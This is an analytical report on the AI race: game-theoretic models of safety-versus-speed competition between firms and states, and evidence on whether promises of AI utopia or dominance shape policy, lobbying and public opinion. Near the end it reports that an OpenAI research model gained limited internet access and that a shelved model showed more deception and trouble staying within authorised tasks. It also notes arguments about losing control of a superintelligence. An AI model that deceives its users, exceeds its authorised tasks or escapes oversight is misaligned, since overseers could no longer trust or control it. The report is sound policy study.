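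Expected value can also be a poor guide when people repeat a gamble. Suppose someone gets ten chances to triple their remaining years, each with a 50 percent risk of death. Each gamble raises their expected remaining years by half. Accepting all ten multiplies those expected years by almost 58 but leaves only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving.

Bostrom treats superintelligence as a single launch but notes that it may arrive through many smaller steps. If each step carries risk, the risks add up. A government that allowed a 5 percent chance of extinction for each new generation of models would face a 40 percent chance after ten generations. It would have to limit the total risk, allowing less per generation the more generations it expected.

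## Whether a larger prize makes competitors less careful

Bostrom and Jones mostly calculate as if humanity made one choice together. Competitors choose separately, and each may take risks that all of them would reject if they decided jointly. In the best-known model of an AI race, making the whole prize bigger does not change how careful teams are. This is surprising, because a bigger prize would seem to encourage more risk, just as athletes have more reason to cheat at the Olympics than at a village sports day. In the model, teams' care depends on what share of the prize they would still get if another team won.

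### A race in which carelessness buys speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the team's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

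The width of the range of capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by being careless. If μ is 1, a team can make up the largest possible gap in capability by dropping every precaution. If μ is 10, the more capable team nearly always wins anyway.

Unlike a single decision-maker, the teams can also feel enmity, which is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe success than its own. In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

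Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by 1/μ points. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times enmity, because whoever wins, the AI only works with that probability. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

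safety = μ / (*n* × enmity).

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With μ = 1, four teams that are bitter enemies end up with a safety level of 0.25 and a 75 percent chance of disaster. They would all prefer that everyone were safer. But if all four chose a safety level of 0.5, a team that lowered its own by one percentage point would gain half a point from its better chance of winning and lose only a quarter of a point from the added danger, so each would cut its safety.

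Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble on safety, and one of them wins if all the teams are weak. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, because the second-place team would otherwise cut its own precautions and overtake it. With two bitter enemies and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's.

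In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption of ignorance was fairly realistic, since nobody knew how hard it would be to build such an AI. The assumption is less realistic in 2026 because evaluators publish detailed comparisons of the leading models.

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

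### Dividing the prize

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a given number. This report extends their model by dividing the prize into a part *A* that every team gets and a part *R* that only the winner gets. If the winner's AI works, the winner receives *A* + *R* and every other team receives *A*. After a disaster, no team receives anything. Enmity is then *R* / (*A* + *R*), the share of the prize that only the winner gets.

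With four teams and μ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Shared part (*A*) | Winner's part (*R*) | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

The second and fourth rows have the same total prize. When nobody knows any team's capability, safety is 0.25 if the winner takes the whole prize and 1 if three quarters of it is shared. This partly supports Drexler's hope that a large enough shared gain would make fighting over the rest pointless, but teams that can see how they compare still run a 39 percent risk. The last row also gives some support to Sarah Kreps's suggestion that openness could make a race safer, since the risk there is lower when everyone knows everything than when each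 team knows only its own position.

Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves enmity unchanged, as the first two rows show. A bigger prize can still do harm by attracting more competitors. If the last row's prize grew tenfold and eight teams entered instead of four, safety would fall from 1 to 0.5 in the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

A more important exception is that a disaster might also destroy what people already have, which does not grow when somebody promises a larger prize. In the formula, existing wealth and life count towards the shared part, because everyone keeps them unless there is a disaster. Suppose they are worth 3 to each of the four teams, and the race adds a prize of 1 for the winner alone. Enmity is then 0.25, and the teams take full precautions. If the winner's prize rises to 10, enmity rises to 0.77 and safety falls to about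 0.33. But if every team benefits from 7.5 of those 10 units whoever wins, enmity is 0.19 and the teams again take full precautions.

A larger prize can make competitors less careful if it is mainly an advantage over rivals, as Aschenbrenner describes. Promises of abundance should make them more careful, as long as each competitor expects a share even if a rival wins. An American official who believes that China would keep every cure to itself, for example, would not have that reason to be careful.

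### Contests for a fixed reward

Economists usually model contests differently, and in their models a bigger prize does increase effort. In Gordon Tullock's version, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. Two firms lobbying for a licence worth $100 million will each spend $25 million, and if the licence is worth $200 million, each will spend $50 million.

The difference lies in what competitors give up. A lobbyist spends dollars, which are worth the same however valuable the licence is. A team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues risks the prize itself when it cuts corners, so it has more to lose when the prize is larger. Real AI companies do both. A larger prize gives them a reason to buy more chips and hire more people, which speeds up the race even if nobody becomes more willing to risk a disaster.

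*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can each develop AGI carefully or accelerate. If either accelerates, both suffer a fixed loss from the added danger. If a careful country has a 20 percent chance of beating one that accelerates, and two countries that choose alike have equal chances, then accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 percent to 80. The country benefits overall if 0.3 times the winner's part of the prize is more than the loss from the danger. For example, if the winner's part is 10, accelerating is worthwhile when the loss is below 3.

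In that case the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is above 3, each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is too, so they face a coordination problem instead.

The shared part of the prize does not affect this result, because Abraham and colleagues treat the harm from danger separately from the benefits. Linking the two, which they mention as a possible extension, would make a big difference. If a disaster also destroyed the shared benefits, promising more abundance would increase the loss and give both countries more reason to be careful.

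In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries can also earn ordinary returns from AI each year until AGI arrives. In that case, cooperation is harder when AGI seems close. Suppose that accelerating while the rival is careful would be worth 2 units when AGI arrives, after subtracting the danger. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, cooperation holds as long as careful development earns at least 0.22 units a year more than accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 2 units a year more. Anyone who shares the AI Futures Project's expectation of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 should expect this kind of cooperation to be difficult.

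### Companies racing inside one country

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three American companies that divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and building stronger models. A disaster at any one company destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each company keeps a basic value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize, but not certain to.

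Gan's model starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan adjusts the strength of the contest until companies in the model choose that speed, so the 75 percent is an assumption, not a finding. The comparison with other arrangements is more informative. If one rule set the same pace for all three companies to maximise their combined value, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6 percent.

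Gan also varies how much of the companies' total value they are competing for, while keeping the strength of the contest fixed.

| Contested prize as a share of total value | Computing power spent on stronger models | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

Doubling both the prize and each company's basic value would not change how careful the companies are, so here too the division of the prize matters more than its size. But the basic value includes only what the companies themselves would own, so it leaves out benefits to other people, such as cancer cures. Abundance makes a company more careful only if the company cares about it or gets paid for it, and Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture about 2 percent of a technology's value suggests that the company would be paid for very little of that abundance.

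A company that slows down alone does not achieve much either. If one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only a little and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57. Gan is therefore sceptical of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The signatories promise internal controls and outside audits, but the accord does not limit their speed and has no penalties. If such audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 5 percent to 25, the companies in the model would race faster in response, and the risk would still be 54 percent.

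These numbers depend heavily on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. That is still a large improvement, but competition for the prize then accounts for less than half of the gap on average. Most of the rest arises because each company ignores the danger it creates for the others.

### When a government would rather pause

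*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause and make their system completely safe. A state that races and wins faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses as its rival races is more likely to lose.

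They describe the stakes with two numbers, the winner's advantage and the cost of losing control, but their formulas depend only on a combination of the two that works out to be the same as enmity. For evenly matched states in their main example, the results are:

- If enmity is above about 0.39, both states race.
- If it is between about 0.10 and 0.39, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and will otherwise race.
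- If it is below about 0.10, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Suppose victory is 2 units better than defeat, and catastrophe is 6 units worse than defeat. Enmity is the gap between victory and defeat divided by the gap between victory and catastrophe, which is 2/8, or 0.25, so a joint pause can last. If the advantage from victory rises to 6, enmity becomes 6/12, or 0.5, and both states race. If victory and defeat both improve by 4 units instead, enmity falls to 2/12, or about 0.17, and the joint pause can still last.

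States are more willing to pause when they are ahead than when they are behind. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would pause even if its rival kept racing, provided enmity was below about 0.5. The follower would join only if enmity was below about 0.2, because racing alone would raise its chance of winning from 10 percent to 33 percent. Between those two levels, the leader would pause and the follower would race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This weakens the hope that an American lead would make a joint pause easier, since the country that is behind also has to agree.

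More uncertainty about who would win makes pausing easier. When Roussel and colleagues double their measure of uncertainty, evenly matched states can keep up a joint pause whenever enmity is below about 0.57.

The model assumes an optimistic outcome for a moratorium, in which both states pause and one of them still ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence. A real ban might last for decades, or end with a system that is only somewhat safer. The 15 percent risk from racing is a guess based on surveys of researchers. If the risk were 5 percent and racing saved correspondingly less time, the limit for a joint pause would fall from 0.39 to about 0.25.

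Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control, which would make a joint pause more likely. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. Most of the official actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

For companies, the answer may change over time. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily. Evenly matched firms pause if AI is not too far ahead of safety research, but race once the gap is large. In between, they may settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other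 to do. Faster safety research and more patience both favour pacing. Waiting until the danger is obvious could therefore be a mistake, because by then the firms might no longer have a reason to slow down.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also imply that racing is self-defeating. They accept two of these assumptions for the sake of argument: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and care most about their own survival. They then examine three stages of the race.

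The first is the contest itself. Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, Katzke and Futerman think a rival that expects to lose has reason to attack first, and they see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand the stakes, but then it isn't racing and nobody needs to beat it. The leader might keep its progress secret, but enormous data centres make that hard. Or the rival might believe it can still win, but then the race is close and leaves no time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing the technology has more reason to attack.

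If the leader finishes without a war, it still has to control what it has built, and a system that can defeat every other army can also defeat the leader's own. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But sudden leaps are also the hardest to control, because safety methods that worked on weaker systems may fail and there is little time to develop new ones.

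An American project meant to defend democracy could end it even if the AI system were perfectly obedient, because a handful of people could control the system. Amodei has the same worry about an army of drones. Building the system quickly and in secret would add to the danger.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0, though their printed table reverses these two scores. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. They therefore believe that even quite imperfect inspections could be enough.

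Aschenbrenner would reject those scores, because his hopes for an American lead imply that winning alone is better than a joint halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table ranks those two outcomes the same way, which makes their version of the race a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a lone winner could avoid war, keep control and remain a democracy. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to doubt all three but do not estimate how likely each failure is.

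They also show why a dangerous race can still be rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will go ahead. If inspections reduced the chance of China building it to 5 percent, the United States would wait. Their argument therefore supports seeking an agreement more than stopping without one.

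### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as one person with stable goals. But a president who serves four years might prefer an AI boom now to a lower risk of catastrophe under a successor. A government might also join a pause and then lose the next election to a party that promised to end it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such contests inside a country can override its long-term interests.

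The competitors in these models also agree on how dangerous their shortcuts are, whereas real experts disagree enormously. Suppose four equally capable companies all want to avoid a disaster, but one thinks the danger is a tenth as large as the others do. That company will take the fewest precautions, so it is the most likely to win. A race therefore tends to give the technology to whoever worries least about it, which is a serious problem if that company has underestimated the danger. This can happen even if a larger prize changes nobody's values.

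An agreement also requires each side to know what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines firms that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they cannot see clearly whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will give up. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That was doubtful when they wrote it in 2024 and is harder to believe now, because companies sell their strongest general-purpose models to the public and also use them for AI research. Inspectors could still count chips and measure electricity, but they would struggle to tell whether a data centre was serving customers or training the next model.

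The race between companies and the race between countries affect each other. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, and Roussel and colleagues leave out companies. An American law could bind all three of Gan's companies and remove their fear of losing to one another. But the pace that suits them best would delay them by 51 months, and the United States is only about four to nine months ahead of China. If the law limited the delay to 12 months, the risk would fall from 75 percent to 47 percent, but a 12-month delay would still use up the whole American lead unless China slowed down too.

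## Whether the promises change what governments, companies and voters do

In models of a race, competitors act on the prize they expect to win. Real governments and companies may instead act on this year's profits or the next election, and mention the prize because it sounds better. People who blame the race on promises of utopia or dominance are making up to four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that powerful people make these promises often, that officials and executives cite them when they make decisions, that the promises cause those decisions, and that they persuade the public. For example, a minister who cuts regulation "to beat China" may have wanted to cut it for years, so citing a promise doesn't show that it caused the decision.

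### How often AI's leaders promise a utopia

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts that AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. The study began with 19 people, including the heads of the largest AI companies and the investors behind OpenAI and Anthropic. It used two texts by each of the seven who had written enough about AI and society.

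Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences. For example, the invented sentence "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind" would get one label for a utopian future and another for treating technology as the driver of progress. Other labels record how a writer responds to worries about AI, for instance by dismissing them or proposing a law. Each label is worth one or two points, and the study adjusts for length. If a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress (two points each) and four that overrate efficiency (one point each), it scores 16 points, or 8 per thousand words. Points for scepticism are then subtracted to give the overall score.

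Ten of the 14 texts combine a utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. In 13 of the 14, the writer admits some risk but then justifies it, plays it down or offers a technical fix. Only Andreessen, in his manifesto, admits no risk.

The authors still differ a great deal. Andreessen's two texts are extremely one-sided, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy are strongly sceptical of the doctrine. Pérez-Urbina classes *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign techno-optimism", in which the writer has utopian hopes but thinks society has to steer the technology. Five of the seven authors became more enthusiastic over time. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote a slightly sceptical article in 2020 about why AI needed regulation, and a strongly enthusiastic one in 2025. Pérez-Urbina warns that such changes may reflect different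 audiences more than different beliefs.

The sample is small, and people are most likely to describe grand visions in long essays about AI and society. The same executives may talk differently to shareholders. Some of the scoring is also debatable. A writer who proposes a technical remedy for a danger gets two points towards the doctrine, so an engineer who recommends better containment software looks more naive than one who recommends nothing. But few people would doubt the basic finding that AI's leaders often promise a utopia.

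Pérez-Urbina does not claim that the texts changed anyone's mind, because showing that would take surveys or experiments. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare Andreessen's manifesto with texts from a group that fears extinction and from Gebru's institute. They conclude only that such narratives "have the potential" to enter policy.

A 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found that official AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Yet these countries have regulated AI very differently. France and Germany approved the European Union's AI Act, while the US Congress has passed nothing like it. Believing that AI is inevitable doesn't seem to commit a government to any particular policy.

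### Winning as a reason to sell chips and to withhold them

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on its cover. It predicts an industrial revolution and a renaissance at once, as well as military and economic benefits for whoever leads. The plan recommends removing regulatory barriers, speeding up permits for data centres, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. It also recommends research into how AI systems work and tests of the strongest models for national security risks, neither of which would obviously speed up AI development.

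Many of these measures would have had supporters even without an AI race. Builders also want faster permits for warehouses and hospitals, and companies in most industries would like fewer rules. The plan shows that officials cite the promised benefits of AI, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen differently without them.

Chip exports are more revealing. The plan called for stricter enforcement of export controls, but nine days before the plan's release, Nvidia had announced that the government would let it resume selling H20 chips to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the decision angered national security experts in Washington.

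David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. In his view, America wins when the world uses American technology. President Biden's officials had restricted chip sales to win the same race, but they were worried about China reaching AGI first. Since the goal of winning can justify both selling chips and withholding them, the decisions have to be explained by what officials mean by winning, or by some other motive. Revenue is one possible motive, since Nvidia agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from chip sales to China.

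### The campaign against state AI laws

Supporters of overriding state AI laws have made much the same argument about China for more than a year. In November 2025 Trump wrote that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". In this case the official text, an executive order he signed the next month, gives the same reason. It describes a race with adversaries for supremacy and says American companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it.

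The argument has been much less successful in Congress.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ban of up to ten years on enforcing state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it |
| November–December 2025 | Another ban, proposed for the annual defence bill | Congress passed the bill without it |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court | State laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them |
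| June 2026 | A draft bill to freeze state laws on AI development for three years | House Democrats rejected it within hours |

Four months after losing the Senate vote, Republican lawmakers were already looking for support for a second attempt, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

In exchange, the 2026 draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that unions and consumer groups still objected, and that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The dispute continued into late November.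 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a group that has opposed every federal attempt since the December order.

Senators who voted against the first ban had many concerns, including children's safety, musicians' rights and the independence of the states. Some of them probably agreed that the United States was racing China but thought these concerns mattered more. So the argument about China can fail even when nearly everyone who hears it accepts that premise.

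Companies also had a reason unrelated to China to want the ban, since it is cheaper to comply with one set of rules than with fifty. Carmakers have argued similarly for decades against California's separate emissions rules. Trump's order may have served that interest, his view of the race, or both, and its text doesn't show which.

### Trump's response to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 AI companies were asking to slow down. Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" on 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation, but he did not want to lose the American lead over China and suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

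A day later he wrote more bluntly, in a post quoted in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026), that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026) reports two further reasons. Trump thought regulation could bankrupt the companies, and he alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

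On 29 September Trump signed the White House accord with the heads of six companies. It calls for each company's board to set up a committee to review safety audit results, and states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he called the accord "morally binding" and praised the executives for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth". He also backed a rapid expansion of data centres and planned a ten-person board to oversee safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). A few days later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

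His administration had also changed course in June, when an order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats this as a sharp change. By August, officials had drafted another order to create a self-regulatory body for the leading developers, but the order stalled (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

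Trump's belief that the United States had to beat China did not change during these months, so it can't explain why he denounced guardrails and then signed a safety accord two weeks later. It may help explain why all the measures he adopted were voluntary and why none limited how fast a company could build stronger models. But a president who disliked regulation for ordinary reasons might have done the same.

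The timing of an earlier decision is more conclusive. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks later said that R1 showed Trump had been right, because the order had held American companies back in a very competitive race. But the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, so DeepSeek provided a better reason for a decision that had already been made.

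### Lobbying, profit and belief

*When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, describes technology companies and investors as power brokers in the supposed race. They have invoked China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The Transformer article based on the paper gives the example of Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". He had earlier warned a congressional panel that China was outspending America on AI. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Samm Sacks, the researcher who was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

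The fate of one California bill suggests that it isn't quite so easy. SB 1047, introduced in 2024, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway, by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

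Newsom vetoed the bill, as the lobbyists wanted, but his veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give people a false sense of security. He may have had unstated reasons, since some of the state's biggest companies opposed the bill, but the veto is weak evidence that the warning about China worked. A year later he signed the milder law that Anthropic supported.

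Lobbyists also spend money on elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that would help China take the lead. Meta set up two funds. These groups can succeed without persuading anyone about China or utopia, because politicians may simply learn that the industry will spend heavily against them if they oppose it. In the 2024 elections the cryptocurrency industry's fund, a model for Leading the Future, spent more than $130 million, largely on advertisements that never mentioned cryptocurrency.

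In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan thinks profit explains nearly all of this. Talk of superintelligence justifies enormous valuations for companies without a steady income, and makes ordinary regulation look trivial. His best example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Employees who had joined to help humanity threatened to leave, and many of the employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and the board members who had tried to restrain him resigned.

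Commercial interest is a good predictor of what companies want. Nvidia sells chips, and it opposes export controls because it thinks America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which uses chips and competes with Chinese developers, supports the controls because it thinks America wins by keeping its lead. If the race determined their positions, the two companies would be more likely to agree.

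But the profit motive is hard to separate from the promises, because investors are partly paying for what is promised. O'Sullivan himself writes that they invest because AGI seems near. Promises could therefore speed up the race by attracting money, even if they persuaded nobody in Washington. They would not have to be utopian, since an investor who expects AI to replace half of all office workers already has a reason to buy shares.

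Aschenbrenner shows how belief and financial interest can overlap. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may have become an investor because he sincerely believed his own forecast, but the fund also gives him a financial reason to hope that others believe it.

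The export controls of October 2022 are harder to explain by profit, because they hurt one of America's most successful companies. That August, Nvidia had warned that an early round of restrictions could cost it about $400 million in sales in a single quarter. The concern about AGI described in The Cairo Review is a more plausible explanation. According to Transformer, *Wired* traced much of the preparation for the controls to a few people who had worked together, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford before entering government.

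Yet the government publicly cited weapons, surveillance and military decision-making as its reasons, not AGI. If those officials were thinking about AGI, the prize influenced a major decision without appearing in the official reasons, the reverse of what happened with DeepSeek. Judging the prize's influence only by how often officials mentioned it would then give the wrong answer in both cases. But the evidence is not conclusive, because the military reasons might have been enough on their own.

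(Money also surrounds the critics. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supported two of the research groups that Transformer names as influences on Biden's policy.)

### When developers stop

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is the best evidence that companies in a race can stop. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026),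 OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

These decisions caused delays, but short ones. Eleven days is between 4 and 9 percent of an American lead of four to nine months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new flagship model than OpenAI had planned. Only a much longer delay would show that a company would let a competitor overtake it for the sake of safety.

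OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to be careful. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or does things they have not authorised, and a model that escaped onto the internet could bring lawsuits and new laws. A carmaker that postpones a car with faulty brakes protects its reputation as well as its drivers. O'Sullivan's dismissal of the companies' caution as "safety theatre" seems too cynical here, because a show for the public would hardly have required OpenAI to stop training its best models for eleven days.

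Most AI leaders have asked for something different from what OpenAI did. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown. They may have done so because they were caught in a prisoner's dilemma. But they knew that Trump opposed a slowdown, so they could also have been seeking credit for caution without having to practise it.

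Musk's record is a reason to judge executives by what they do rather than what they say. Of the 19 people in Pérez-Urbina's study, only Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Earlier that month he had incorporated xAI, which went on to build some of the world's largest data centres.

### What the public thinks

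Americans have heard about the race with China for nine years and about AI's coming benefits for longer, but most think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults said so, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly.

Local opposition to data centres is also strong. Schwartz cites a Gallup poll from March in which nearly half of respondents "strongly" opposed building AI data centres in their area. But people can object to a data centre because of their electricity bills or water supply without having any view on superintelligence.

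In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 US adults, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents had to choose between the two, whereas it is easy to favor slower development when a question mentions no downside. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States stay ahead of China in technology.

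Nearly four in five respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 percent wanted to keep the rules, well over half must have held both views. These people agree that the United States should lead, but not that safety rules should give way.

The promises may still have had an effect, because even more people might have wanted a slowdown without them. Measuring the effect requires an experiment in which randomly chosen groups read different messages. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included one in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Some respondents read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to avoid falling behind China. Others read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a control group read neither.

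The warning about falling behind did little to change people's views, but the warning about war reduced support for more spending on military AI. This suggests that fear of China may be less persuasive than lobbyists hope. But the messages were short, the questions were about military AI, and respondents answered more than four years before ChatGPT came out. People who now use AI every day might react differently.

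In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or potential benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. At least for ordinary readers, this is evidence against O'Sullivan's claim that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people AI is already harming. The claim could still be true of legislators, because they have limited time for hearings.

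Neither experiment measured how much risk of catastrophe people would accept to avoid delaying AI, which is the trade-off that matters most in this debate. Researchers could tell one group that AI might cure most cancers by 2036, tell another that China is eight months behind, and tell a control group neither, then ask all three how much risk they would accept to avoid a year's delay. If the first two groups' answers barely differed from the control group's, it would be hard to argue that the promises are winning public consent for the race.

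The race may continue without that consent. Voters can block a data centre by filling a town hall, and ABC News reports that both Republicans and Democrats have begun to distance themselves from such projects. But a few companies decide when to train the next model, and voters can influence those decisions only indirectly, through a Congress that Garekar describes as divided and inactive on AI.
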